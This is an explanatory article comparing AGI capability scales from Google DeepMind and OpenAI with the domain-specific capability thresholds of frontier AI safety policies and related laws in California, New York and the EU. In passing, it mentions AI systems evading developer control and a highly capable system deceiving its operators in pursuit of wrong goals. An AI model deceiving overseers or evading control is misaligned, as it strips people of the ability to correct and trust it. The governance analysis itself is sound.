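# Why AGI scales use a few general levels and AI safety policies use domain-specific thresholds

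## What AGI scales and risk thresholds are

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do most tasks at least as well as a human can, but researchers disagree about exactly what qualifies. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) compares nine definitions, ranging from Alan Turing's imitation game to an argument that the chatbots of 2023 already counted as AGI. The paper proposes replacing a single cutoff with an *AGI scale*, an ordered list of levels describing how generally capable AI systems are, much as engineers had done for self-driving cars.

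People use an AGI scale to judge how far AI has come. They may be newspaper readers, investors, forecasters who need a clearly defined event whose date they can predict, or researchers comparing two models. None of them has to do anything in particular when a system moves up a level.

A company about to release a powerful new model needs to know what it must do before going ahead, and its board and regulators want to know too. Most large AI developers now have a *safety policy* for this purpose, a published document that sets out which capabilities call for which safeguards. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has a Frontier Safety Framework.

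### The basic terms

A *level* is one step of an *ordered scale*, whose steps are ranked but not necessarily evenly spaced. On the scale of Morris and colleagues, for example, a system reaches the level "Competent AGI" when it does at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. The steps on this scale are unevenly spaced, with Competent beginning at the 50th percentile of skilled adults, Expert at the 90th and Exceptional at the 99th.

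Safety policies divide danger into *risk domains*, areas in which AI could contribute to severe harm. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found that the most common domains were biological weapons, cyberattack and the automation of AI research.

Within a domain, the developer writes a *threat model* that describes who could cause which harm, by which steps, and what AI would add. In a simple example, a small group with some university science training tries to produce a known pathogen, and an AI model supplies the expert advice the group lacks.

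The threat model leads to a *capability threshold*, which describes an ability in one risk domain that calls for stated safeguards once a model has it. Google DeepMind's method, as METR quotes it, is to trace the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and set the threshold at the smallest set of abilities a model would need to follow one of those paths. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold matching the example above, which a model crosses if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential and use them.

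An *evaluation* is a test of what a model can do. In an uplift trial, for instance, testers give one group of novices the model and another group only ordinary tools, then compare how far each group gets with the same task. Careless testing is dangerous because a model that fails when prompted poorly may succeed for a more determined user. Seven of the twelve policies in METR's comparison therefore commit the developer to drawing out a model's full ability during testing.

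A *safeguard* is a measure that lowers the risk, such as a classifier, which is a separate program that detects and blocks dangerous user requests and model answers.

Level 3 on the scale of Morris and colleagues and Anthropic's "AI Safety Level 3" are easy to confuse, but their numbers are unrelated. The first is a degree of ability, and the second is a set of safeguards. A model can have those safeguards without being anywhere near that degree of ability.

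### The if-then form

AI safety policies link capability thresholds to safeguards through conditional rules of the form "if a model can do X, then safeguard Y must be in place". A developer can agree to such a rule long before a model meets the condition. Anthropic (2026), announcing the third version of its policy, called these rules "conditional, or if-then, commitments". It explained that when it wrote its first policy in 2023, language models were essentially chat programs, and it wanted rules for dangers that did not yet exist but could arrive quickly.

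In the biology example, the developer starts with the threat model, works out what help from an AI would make the difference for the small group, and states that help as a threshold. It then tests its models for that ability, typically before release and also during training and after release. If a model has the ability, the safeguards become compulsory. Anthropic's safeguards include classifiers, exemptions for trusted users with a legitimate need, and a continuing search for ways around the filters. They also include protecting the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief who had them could run the model without the filters.

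Test results are often less clear than this. Anthropic reports that some of its models definitely came close to a threshold, and that it applied the safeguards to them even though it could not tell whether they had passed the threshold.

If the developer cannot put the safeguards in place, it is supposed to stop. METR found conditions for halting a release in nine of the twelve policies and conditions for halting development in eight.

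Policies differ on when they require safeguards. OpenAI has two levels of threshold. A model that reaches "High" needs sufficient safeguards against misuse before release, while one that reaches "Critical" needs safeguards during development, even if the company doesn't plan to release it. Both are if-then rules, but a developer can satisfy the "High" rule by keeping a model in-house and can't satisfy the "Critical" rule that way.

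They also differ on how firm the "then" is. Since February 2026 Anthropic has kept two lists of safeguards for each threshold: those it plans to adopt whatever its competitors do, and those it thinks the whole industry should adopt but will not promise to adopt alone. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, point out that Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause at the same time. They add that the earlier versions already let the company relax its own safeguards in some circumstances if a rival pressed ahead without equivalent ones.

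An AGI scale does not require a developer to do anything when its model reaches a given level, such as Competent AGI. Morris and colleagues did want each level to come with tests, a list of new risks and changes in how people work with AI. They also suggested adding test items matched to Anthropic's safety levels, which would link points on their scale to particular safeguards.

### Who publishes which scale

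Both kinds of scale date from around September 2023. Anthropic's policy took effect on 19 September. Morris and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, dated their assessment of current systems to the same month and mentioned Anthropic's policy as concurrent work. Ahead of the AI Safety Summit it hosted on 1 and 2 November, the UK government used *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) to encourage the leading developers to publish their safety policies.

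| Organisation | AGI scale | Safety policy |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | none | Responsible Scaling Policy, September 2023 |
| OpenAI | five levels, shown to staff in July 2024 | Preparedness Framework, December 2023 |
| Google DeepMind | *Levels of AGI*, 2023 | Frontier Safety Framework, May 2024 |
| Nine other companies | none in common use | various, all by December 2025 |

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish safety policies, and four more joined later. By December 2025, METR listed twelve that had done so. Besides the three in the table, they were Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve policies, but none in those of Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA.

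Developers revise these documents often. Anthropic's version 3.4, of July 2026, was its ninth in under three years and its fifth in 2026. Google DeepMind was the third frontier company to adopt a policy, according to Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, and had reached its fourth version by April 2026. Any statement about a company's thresholds therefore needs a date.

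### What the law requires

Safety policies began as voluntary documents. Laws in California, New York and the European Union now require them to differing degrees, and Williams and Freund describe the voluntary policies as a foundation for those laws.

These laws also use "threshold" to mean an amount of computation. New York's law covers models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model above 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", its term for large-scale dangers specific to the most advanced models. These thresholds determine whom the law covers, and a developer can calculate the computation used to train a model without testing what the model can do. The thresholds can also become outdated. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety code had five to fifteen companies in mind, but warned that hundreds of models might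 pass the EU's threshold within a few years.

California Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025), and its duties have applied since January 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes it as the first state statute aimed specifically at the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. Developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million must write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework". The framework must describe how the developer defines and assesses its thresholds for catastrophic risk and how it applies safeguards based on the results (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). If the developer materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within thirty days.

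The law has strict requirements for honesty but largely lets developers choose their own safety thresholds. An analysis for the California Assembly noted that the bill set no particular standards and only required developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. A company with weak thresholds could comply by describing them accurately and following them.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act follows the same pattern. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments in March 2026 that aligned it with California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended by New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more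 than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also take one of several forms, such as expert-level help with a chemical or biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control.

The act requires slightly more than California's, because the framework must describe the developer's methods "in detail". Once the act is in force, a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework will commit a violation, and the state attorney general will be able to seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

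The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The Code of Practice, which the European Commission released on 10 July 2025, describes one way to do this, but companies may choose another, and following the code does not conclusively prove compliance. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), these duties began on 2 August 2025 for new models, the Commission could enforce them starting a year later, and models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply.

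The code is more specific than either state law about how a safety policy should be structured. Its text, in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, normally requires a company to set "risk tiers", which are similar to capability thresholds, for each systemic risk. The company must define the tiers in terms of what models can do, make them measurable, and include at least one tier that the model has not reached. It must also outline the safeguards needed at each tier and estimate when its models will pass the highest tier reached so far.

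The code has weaker publication requirements than the two state laws. A developer must give its full framework to the EU's AI Office, but it need only publish a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. Anthropic nonetheless lists the code with those laws as an example of governments requiring developers to create and publish such frameworks.

None of these laws requires an AGI scale or sets the number of steps a safety policy should have. California and New York specify only that a developer's thresholds "may include" several tiers, and the EU code's only firm requirement on number is one tier that has not yet been reached. Designers have therefore been nearly free to choose their own structure. AGI scales have five or six levels, each covering most kinds of mental work, whereas safety policies usually have a separate short list of thresholds for each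 risk domain, each describing one fairly specific ability.

Why do the two kinds of scale differ so much in the number and breadth of their steps, and would adding steps in between improve either of them? On an AGI scale, an added step would be an *intermediate level* with its own meaning, for example between Competent and Expert. In a safety policy, it could be an intermediate level with its own safeguards, or an *alert threshold*, which is a test result set below the capability threshold to warn that a model may cross it before the next full assessment.

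## Why AGI scales have five or six levels

The two best-known AGI scales, from Google DeepMind and OpenAI, have no more than six levels each. Google DeepMind ranks systems by how well they perform compared with people, and OpenAI ranks them by the kind of work they can do.

### Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI"

Morris and colleagues rate a system on both performance and generality. Performance is how well the system does a task compared with people, rated from level 0 to level 5. Generality is the range of tasks it does that well, and is either narrow or general. A narrow system does a clearly defined task or set of tasks, such as playing chess, while a general one does a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The table combines the two ratings and includes some examples from their paper.

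| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 No AI | no AI involved | calculator software | people doing small online jobs through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1 Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a simple rule-based program | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2 Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | none yet |
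| 3 Expert | at least the 90th percentile | DALL-E 2 | none yet |
| 4 Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none yet |
| 5 Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | none yet (the authors call it artificial superintelligence) |

The percentiles are based only on adults who have the skill in question. For English writing, that means adults who are literate and fluent in English, which sets a much higher standard than a random sample of humanity would. Only level 1 uses an unskilled person for comparison. Level 4 was originally called "Virtuoso" and is now called "Exceptional".

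A level describes what a system can do, which may be more than its users get out of it. "Levels of AGI" rated DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator, as Expert because its pictures were better than most people could draw, but not as Exceptional because it sometimes drew hands with the wrong number of fingers. The paper added that DALL-E 2 might be only Competent in practice, since most people couldn't write prompts good enough to get its best work.

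A general system has to reach a level on only most tasks, so it can perform well above that level on some. "Levels of AGI" rated ChatGPT and its rivals, as of September 2023, as Competent at short essays and simple code. They were only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right, so their overall level was Emerging.

Morris and colleagues don't specify how many tasks count as "most". They expect that a system will have to pass a very high percentage of tasks, but probably not all, since individual people also have uneven abilities and still count as generally intelligent. They also leave open which tasks to include and whether some, such as learning a new skill, should be required.

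The same paper has a separate scale for autonomy, also with six levels. They run from a human doing everything, through AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator and expert, to AI as a fully autonomous agent. More capable systems make more of these levels workable, but people can still choose a lower one. For example, a driving instructor may want a car with no automation, however good self-driving cars become.

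### OpenAI's five levels

OpenAI showed its staff a list of five levels on 9 July 2024 and planned to share it with investors and other outsiders later, according to the business news site PYMNTS. The news outlet Bloomberg reproduced a company document defining the levels, and Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) passed on the definitions:

1. Chatbots, which can hold a conversation
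2. Reasoners, which solve problems as well as people do
3. Agents, which can take actions
4. Innovators, which can help with invention
5. Organizations, which can do the work of a whole organization

Bloomberg reported that a Reasoner solves basic problems as well as someone with a doctorate who has no tools, and that an Agent can act for a user for several days. It also reported that managers had told staff the company's systems were at level 1 and close to level 2.

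The only human benchmark on this scale is a person with a doctorate. The scale has no percentiles and no rule about how many tasks a system must manage. It's hard to say how much a system must help with an invention to count as an Innovator, or how reliable it must be to count as an Agent. Axios suggested that "human-level problem solving" could prove as hard to specify as AGI itself.

The list doesn't mention AGI either. Goldman (2024) asked in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress* whether AGI would arrive at level 4, level 5 or an unlisted level 6. The technology news site The Decoder matched AGI to level 5, because OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Morris and colleagues had already placed that definition at Exceptional, the second-highest level of their own scale. Goldman suspected that the vagueness suited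 OpenAI. The company's agreements with Microsoft covered only pre-AGI technology, and OpenAI's board decided when AGI had arrived.

Ranking kinds of activity also assumes that AI systems will master them in a fixed order, which may not happen. A system could book travel and file expenses for a week without being able to solve doctoral-level physics problems, and another could solve the problems but never act on anyone's behalf. Google DeepMind's researchers avoid assuming an order by giving autonomy its own scale, so a system doesn't have to act independently to count as an expert. OpenAI said it might adjust its levels over time, according to the cryptocurrency news site ForkLog, which cited Bloomberg.

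Whether AGI scales have five or six levels depends partly on whether level 0 counts. Morris and colleagues number theirs from 0 ("No AI") to 5, which makes six, but in their conclusion they leave out level 0 and refer to "five levels of performance". OpenAI's scale has five levels and no level 0. Any AI system is past level 0, so both scales have five levels where one could be placed.

### One system on three different levels

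An invented example shows how much information is lost when a system's results are reduced to a single level. Suppose testers measure a general system on ten abilities and find that it scores at these percentiles of skilled adults: 99.5, 99, 95, 92, 90, 85, 60, 55, 40 and 10. This list is the system's *capability profile*. The next step is to count how many abilities reach each cut-off.

| Level | Cut-off | Abilities that reach it |
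|---|---|---|
| Competent | 50th percentile | 8 of 10 |
| Expert | 90th percentile | 5 of 10 |
| Exceptional | 99th percentile | 2 of 10 |
| Superhuman | better than everyone | 0 of 10 |

If a system must reach a level on more than half of the ten abilities, this one is Competent, because it reaches Competent on eight and Expert on only five. If at least half is enough, it is Expert. If it must reach the level on all ten, it is Emerging, because its scores at the 40th and 10th percentiles are below Competent. This last rating assumes that someone at the 10th percentile of skilled adults still does as well as an unskilled person.

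So the same test results could put the system at any of three levels. If "most" has its ordinary meaning, the system is Competent. Morris and colleagues expect a stricter rule, though, and mention 90 percent of tasks as an example. Under that rule the system would need nine abilities at the 50th percentile. It has eight, so it would be Emerging.

Under the "more than half" rule, raising the sixth ability from the 85th percentile to the 90th moves the system from Competent to Expert, while raising the weakest ability from the 10th percentile to the 49th doesn't change its level under any of these rules. The level also depends on how the testers divide up the abilities. If they split the strongest ability into two and the system scores above the 90th percentile on both, it has six Expert abilities out of eleven and moves up a level without having improved at anything.

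A second system that scores at the 55th percentile on all ten abilities is Competent under every rule. The two systems share a level under the "more than half" rule. If all ten abilities must pass, the second system ranks above the first, even though the first does better on seven of the ten. Someone choosing a system to write software, or worried about cyberattacks, would want to know which ability was at 99.5.

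Morris and colleagues knew about this problem and warned that the order in which a system acquires skills could affect safety, for instance if it learned a lot of chemical engineering before sound ethical reasoning. They therefore recommended that developers document the mixture of levels behind each model's overall rating.

### A template from self-driving cars

Morris and colleagues say the idea of levels came from SAE International, an engineering standards body that publishes six levels of driving automation, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). They wrote that these levels had made it possible to discuss policy and progress on self-driving cars clearly, and they wanted the same for AGI. Their performance and autonomy scales both run from 0 to 5, starting with no AI. They don't say that they copied the number of levels, but it's a reasonable guess. The case for SAE's influence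 on OpenAI is weaker. Axios remarked that the company's ladder resembled the schemes for autonomous vehicles, but that is a journalist's comparison, not evidence of how OpenAI chose its levels.

The template fits less well than the matching number of levels suggests. The levels of driving automation describe who is responsible for what. At level 2 the driver must watch the road constantly, and at level 3 the driver may look away but must take over when the car alerts them. Each boundary changes somebody's responsibilities, which doesn't happen when an AI system passes the 90th percentile of skilled adults. The autonomy scale of Morris and colleagues is much closer to the driving levels, and so, more loosely, is OpenAI's list.

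Borrowing may therefore explain why the scale runs from 0 to 5, but not why the cut-offs fall at the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles. "Levels of AGI" doesn't defend those numbers. They can be read in terms of the share of skilled adults who still match or outperform the system, which falls from a half to a tenth, then to a hundredth, then to zero. These steps are neat, but cut-offs at 50, 75, 90, 95 and 99 would be just as neat and would give the scale more levels.

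### How many categories people can tell apart

Perhaps people can't make use of more than a handful of levels. Psychologists have studied the related problem of how many answers a questionnaire should offer for about a century. Many discussions cite George Miller's 1956 article "The magical number seven, plus or minus two". According to Preston and Colman's *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales* (2000), Miller suggested that people can distinguish only about seven different items, give or take two. This would limit how many grades they can use when judging how large something is along a single dimension.

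Preston and Colman asked 149 people, most of them undergraduates at the University of Leicester, to rate a shop or restaurant they knew. Each person first gave an overall mark out of 100, then answered the same five questions, about things such as promptness of service, on eleven different scales. There was one scale of each length from 2 to 11 points and one of 101 points, and each person got them in a different random order. One to three weeks later, 129 of the participants filled in the whole questionnaire again.

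The shortest scales did worst. The correlation between people's first and second answers was 0.86 for the three-point scale, 0.91 for five points and 0.94 for eight and nine, but fell to 0.90 for 101 points. Respondents also rated, out of 100, how well each scale let them express their feelings. The two-point scale got 18, the five-point scale 64 and the ten-point scale 76. They found the five-point scale slightly easier to use than the others. Preston and Colman recommended scales of seven, nine or ten points and thought the popularity of five-point scales was less justified.

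This weakens the psychological case for five levels, but the study doesn't show that five is a bad number, since the five-point scale's repeat reliability didn't differ significantly from that of any other length. Other research is more favourable to short scales. *Using a Mixed IRT Model to Assess the Scale Usage* reports a general finding in favour of four to six categories, or seven. *Literature review to assemble the evidence for response scales* describes an analysis of health questionnaires that favoured four to six, because with longer scales the analysts usually had to merge two or more options. *Searching for the optimal number of response alternatives* summarises an older review by Cox, which found that no single number suits every purpose, that two or three options are too few, and that more than nine brings no benefit.

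Five and six fall within most of these ranges, and seven falls within nearly all of them. A more basic problem with the argument is that the people in these studies judged by feel. Someone who rates an AI system properly on the Google DeepMind scale would compare its test scores with those of a human sample, and a spreadsheet can sort the results into a hundred percentiles. A limit on people's judgement would matter more for readers, who have to remember what "Expert" means and how it differs from "Exceptional", but Preston and Colman's respondents didn't have to remember definitions like these. Morris and colleagues don't cite Miller, so this explanation comes from outside their paper, and it rests on a loose analogy.

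Longer scales also work well in other fields. NASA's technology readiness levels run from 1, where researchers have observed the basic principles, to 9, where the finished system has worked on a real mission. At level 4 a component works in the laboratory, and at level 7 a prototype works in space. An engineer can tell a 6 from a 7 by checking whether the prototype has flown, without having to judge fine differences in magnitude.

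The Torino scale, which astronomers use to describe the danger from asteroids, runs from 0 to 10. It combines the probability of a collision with the energy the collision would release, both of which astronomers can calculate. The asteroid Apophis reached 4 in December 2004 before better observations brought it back down to 0. The scale's designers also sorted its eleven numbers into five colours, from white to red, so that a newspaper reader who doesn't know the difference between a 5 and a 6 can still understand "orange". The colours look like a concession to the limits Miller described, but only for those readers, since the designers kept the finer numbers for everyone else.

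### The missing tests

AGI researchers have no measure as firm as NASA's engineers checking whether something has flown or astronomers calculating an orbit. Morris and colleagues call their placement of systems in the table approximate and write that unambiguous classification will require a standard set of tasks, which they didn't try to build. More than two years later, in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, proposed rating ten mental faculties separately. They still found large gaps in the available tests, with few good ones for attention, learning, social understanding or metacognition (a system's knowledge of its own thinking). Many of the good tests were public, so the answers might have been in a model's training data.

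Even if researchers can barely place a system on a five-level scale, adding levels could still be useful for some abilities. Suppose *n* skilled adults take a test and an AI system beats a share *p* of them. The standard error of that share, meaning the typical error from having tested these particular people and not others, is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With 100 people and a system at the 50th percentile, this is √(0.5 × 0.5/100), or 5 percentile points. At the 75th percentile it is about 4.3. So for any ability that already has a decent test, 100 people are plenty to tell the 50th percentile from the 75th, and the human sample doesn't rule out a level between Competent and Expert.

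Morris and colleagues included a superhuman level, Level 5, even though it is harder to verify than an extra level in the middle of the scale would be. Superhuman means better than every human, and nobody can test every human. Burnell and colleagues describe a system at the 99th percentile of their sample on all ten faculties. They mention that one could require a score above the sample's best person, but point out that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify.

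Limited evidence also makes it hard to place systems on the existing levels. In the invented profile, the rating depended on whether one ability was at the 85th percentile or the 90th. If 100 people take the test, the standard error at the 85th percentile is about 3.6 points, so the choice of people could decide whether the system is rated Competent or Expert. A scale with fewer levels has fewer boundaries where this can happen, but each mistake moves the system by a larger step. The shortage of tests explains disagreement about a system's level much better than it explains why there are five levels.

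### A name and a meaning for each level

Morris and colleagues wanted to use their levels to list new risks as well as to score systems. For example, they linked Expert AGI to economic disruption and job losses, and Exceptional AGI and superintelligence to the risk that a system might deceive its operators in pursuit of the wrong goal.

"Levels of AGI" also uses its levels to accommodate different definitions of AGI. The claim that the chatbots of 2023 were already AGI fits at Emerging. Several well-known definitions fit at Competent, including that of Shane Legg, a co-author of the paper who helped to popularise the term. The definition in OpenAI's charter fits at Exceptional.

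A level at the 75th percentile would be hard to justify in this way. No famous definition of AGI belongs there, no new danger obviously begins there, and readers would have trouble placing a word like "proficient" between "competent" and "expert". This is an inference from the scale's design, not an argument the paper makes. *Maximum Versus Meaningful Discrimination in Scale Response* (Viswanathan and Sudman, 1992) does make the general argument for questionnaires, recommending the number of categories that are meaningful to respondents, where earlier researchers had tried to extract as many distinctions as possible. OpenAI's list fits this advice, since each of its levels is a noun with a short explanation.

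Examples seem to matter less than names in getting a scale adopted. When Morris and colleagues published their scale, every level for narrow AI had a familiar example. Four of the six levels for general AI had none, but the scale still caught on.

The number of levels a writer needs also depends on what they want to discuss. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) uses only two levels. Its AGI level is Competent AGI, and its ASI (artificial superintelligence) level is a system that outperforms large, well-coordinated groups of human experts at virtually everything. Two of the paper's co-authors, Legg and Allan Dafoe, also worked on the earlier scale.

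They justify this coarseness with the Legg-Hutter score, a theoretical measure of intelligence that averages an agent's performance over all computable tasks, giving simpler tasks more weight. Nobody can compute the score exactly, but it is continuous, so no natural boundary marks where AGI begins. They conclude that they don't need an exact threshold as long as AGI and ASI are far apart. They say a system at expert level in every area would fall between the two, and that their purpose doesn't require finer distinctions.

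If intelligence lies on a continuum, the number of levels in a scale is a convention. Morris and colleagues had an existing format that ran from 0 to 5, and enough names, risks and rival definitions to fill it. This explains the number of levels better than the limits of human judgement or the lack of tests do.

### Years on one level

AI systems can improve a great deal without moving up a coarse scale. Genewein and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that current models were superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to be AGI. On that view, every general system was still at Emerging, the level at which one scale had put ChatGPT in 2023. Yet by then, according to Genewein and colleagues, AI had produced a proof about the equations of fluid flow (a finite-time blowup in the forced Navier–Stokes problem), translated a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in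 under two weeks, and found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system.

AI moved up OpenAI's scale quickly over much the same period. OpenAI put itself at level 1 in July 2024. The achievements on that list would satisfy the wording of level 2 (problem-solving), level 3 (taking actions over several days) and level 4 (helping with invention), though they didn't come quite in that order. Genewein and colleagues also list inventions that AI had made by 2025, a year before the two-week translation, including faster methods of multiplying matrices and improved chip circuits. In roughly the same years, then, AI made no progress on one scale and moved up about three levels on the other. By September 2026 OpenAI was presenting its GPT-6 Astra model as the start of the "AGI era", according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026).

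Morris and colleagues had anticipated some of this in 2023, when they wrote that progress between levels might not be steady and that a system able to learn new skills might reach the next level much faster. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) gave a fuller reply in January 2026 in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, which discusses "jaggedness", the tendency of AI systems to be brilliant at some tasks and poor at others that most people find easy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes the same observation and concludes that a single metric can hardly capture such systems. Morris, Altman and colleagues agree that a level alone is not enough, but they keep it as a floor of general ability and propose publishing it with a profile of the spikes, the areas where a system performs above that floor.

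They also propose a jaggedness index, which measures how uneven a system's abilities are. For each task, testers take the system's score, subtract the human average and divide by the human standard deviation, which gives a *z*-score. They cap it at plus or minus 3, so that one result far above human level can't dominate the index. The index is the standard deviation of these *z*-scores across all the tasks. In an illustration using only two tests, one of mathematics and one of visual reasoning, it fell from 1.50 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.91 for Gemini 3 Pro, mostly because the newer model had caught up at visual reasoning.

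The invented system with ten abilities has an index of about 1.14 if human ability follows a normal distribution, while the system at the 55th percentile on everything has an index of 0. The index therefore separates two systems that can share the level Competent, as intended. But it stays at 1.14 if the same ten percentiles are reassigned among the ten abilities, so only the full profile shows whether the system is at the 99.5th percentile in poetry or in breaking into computers.

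Calling the level a floor also changes what it means. The 2023 rule required performance on *most* tasks, but a floor sounds much more like *every* task, and the 2026 paper at one point describes it as holding across all skills. The invented system would be Competent under the first reading and Emerging under the second, and the two papers don't settle which is right.

The 2026 paper argues that a model with a floor at Emerging is less likely to have significant effects on society, safety or jobs, even if it is very strong in a few areas, because such effects probably require some minimum of memory or planning. Genewein and colleagues hold that no system had reached Competent AGI by June 2026. If they are right, models with a floor at Emerging were already finding hundreds of security flaws in Linux, which counts against the paper's claim.

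Morris, Altman and colleagues warn that a spike could surprise anyone who tracks only the floor. They also note that the developers' safety policies already focus on detecting spikes in particular dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

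## Why safety policies have separate thresholds for each domain

A capability profile shows where a model is unusually strong, but a developer still has to decide when an ability becomes too strong, which depends on the harm it could enable. Good advice on laboratory work and skill at finding software flaws would help different people do different kinds of damage, and a developer would need different safeguards to stop them. Developers therefore start with a harm and work back to the ability that would make it possible.

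### From a harm to a threshold

Google calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. The method in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1 of its policy, amounts to five steps: choose a severe harm, trace the path to it, identify the people who might take that path, find the smallest set of model abilities that would let them take it, and choose safeguards to block it.

Google refers to harm "at severe scale" but gives no figure. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), severe harm means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. New York's law sets the minimum at fifty deaths or serious injuries. OpenAI chose a high bar so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size. With a lower bar, more paths to harm would qualify, and the company would probably need more thresholds.

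An attacker has to develop a weapon, prepare it and use it, and which of these stages is difficult depends on the attacker. A state laboratory already has experts, so it gains little from an AI model's advice. Google's threshold concerns "low to medium resourced actors", and OpenAI's concerns novices, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background. Such people may have time and money but lack specialist knowledge, so a model that supplies it could make a large difference.

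To find the smallest set of abilities that matters, a developer would estimate an attacker's chance of completing each stage of an attack. Suppose an attack has four stages, and a small group has a 90 percent chance of completing the first and the last but only a 10 percent chance of completing each of the two in the middle. If the stages are independent, the group's chance of completing all four is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9, or about 0.8 percent.

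- A model that makes the first stage certain raises the chance to 0.9 percent.
- A model that raises one middle stage to 80 percent raises it to about 6.5 percent.
- A model that does this for both middle stages raises it to about 52 percent.

The threshold should therefore describe the abilities needed for the middle stages. Whether help with one stage is enough to meet it depends on how much extra risk the developer will accept and how many groups would try. Google's wording allows for both, because its threshold refers to additional *expected* harm, which is the number of attempts multiplied by the chance of success and the damage each success would do. Nobody knows these numbers well, and developers rely heavily on expert judgement.

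According to AIGI (2025), an AI governance group at the University of Oxford, one benefit of setting risk tiers is that people must decide how much risk they will take when they define an unacceptable level. The tier then gives them a definite trigger for stronger precautions.

The developer also has to state what it compares the model's help with. Google uses a world without generative AI, and OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021. Anthropic, for one of its thresholds, uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A fixed date matters because models improve in small steps. If a developer compared each model only with the previous one, every step could look harmless while the total help grew very large.

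The final step is to choose safeguards. An attacker could get help from a dangerous model by using the product or by stealing the model's weights. Classifiers, account monitoring and identity checks block the first route, and computer security blocks the second. How strong the security must be depends on the actor the developer had in mind earlier. Google reasons that the people who would gain most from help with a biological weapon probably couldn't carry out a very sophisticated theft.

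Google sets a recommended security level for each threshold in advance, but not the safeguards on use. Its staff build and test these safeguards, then write a *safety case*, an argument that the risk has fallen to an acceptable level. An internal governance body has to accept the argument before Google releases the model.

### Different harms need different safeguards

Google's five Critical Capability Levels cover four kinds of ability. Three of them concern misuse:

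- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons
- help with high-impact cyberattacks
- manipulation that substantially changes people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations

The other two thresholds concern AI research. A model crosses the acceleration threshold when its use has made AI progress substantially faster than the historical rate. It crosses the automation threshold when it can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost.

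Google recommends a security level for each threshold, using a scale from the research organisation RAND on which higher levels protect against more capable thieves. Google added level 2+, which is RAND's level 2 plus protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals or other non-state groups.

Google calls for security level 2+ at all three misuse thresholds, but for different reasons. Defences against some CBRN weapons are hard to build, so a leaked model could do great damage, though the people likely to misuse it are not highly skilled at stealing models. Models that help with cyberattacks may attract more skilled thieves, since well-resourced states might want them. But Google expects automated defence and social adaptation to limit the damage, and thinks stronger security is probably not worth the harm to innovation. Manipulation causes harm more slowly, and Google thinks society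 can defend itself.

Models that can do AI research get stronger protection because a thief could use them to build other dangerous models. Google recommends security level 3 for models that accelerate this research. It goes no higher because it expects the speed-up to come from whole systems of models built into how a company works, which makes the weights alone less valuable. For models that can fully automate the research, it recommends level 4, even though this would hinder innovation, because a thief with enough computing power might soon reach abilities far beyond those in the other thresholds. Google adds that level 4 would help only if the whole industry adopted it.

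If Google had one threshold for every domain, it would have to protect a persuasive chatbot and an automated AI researcher equally, which would mean too much protection for the chatbot or too little for the researcher. This is a good argument for separating misuse from AI research, but a weaker one for separating the three kinds of misuse, because the recommended security is the same for all three.

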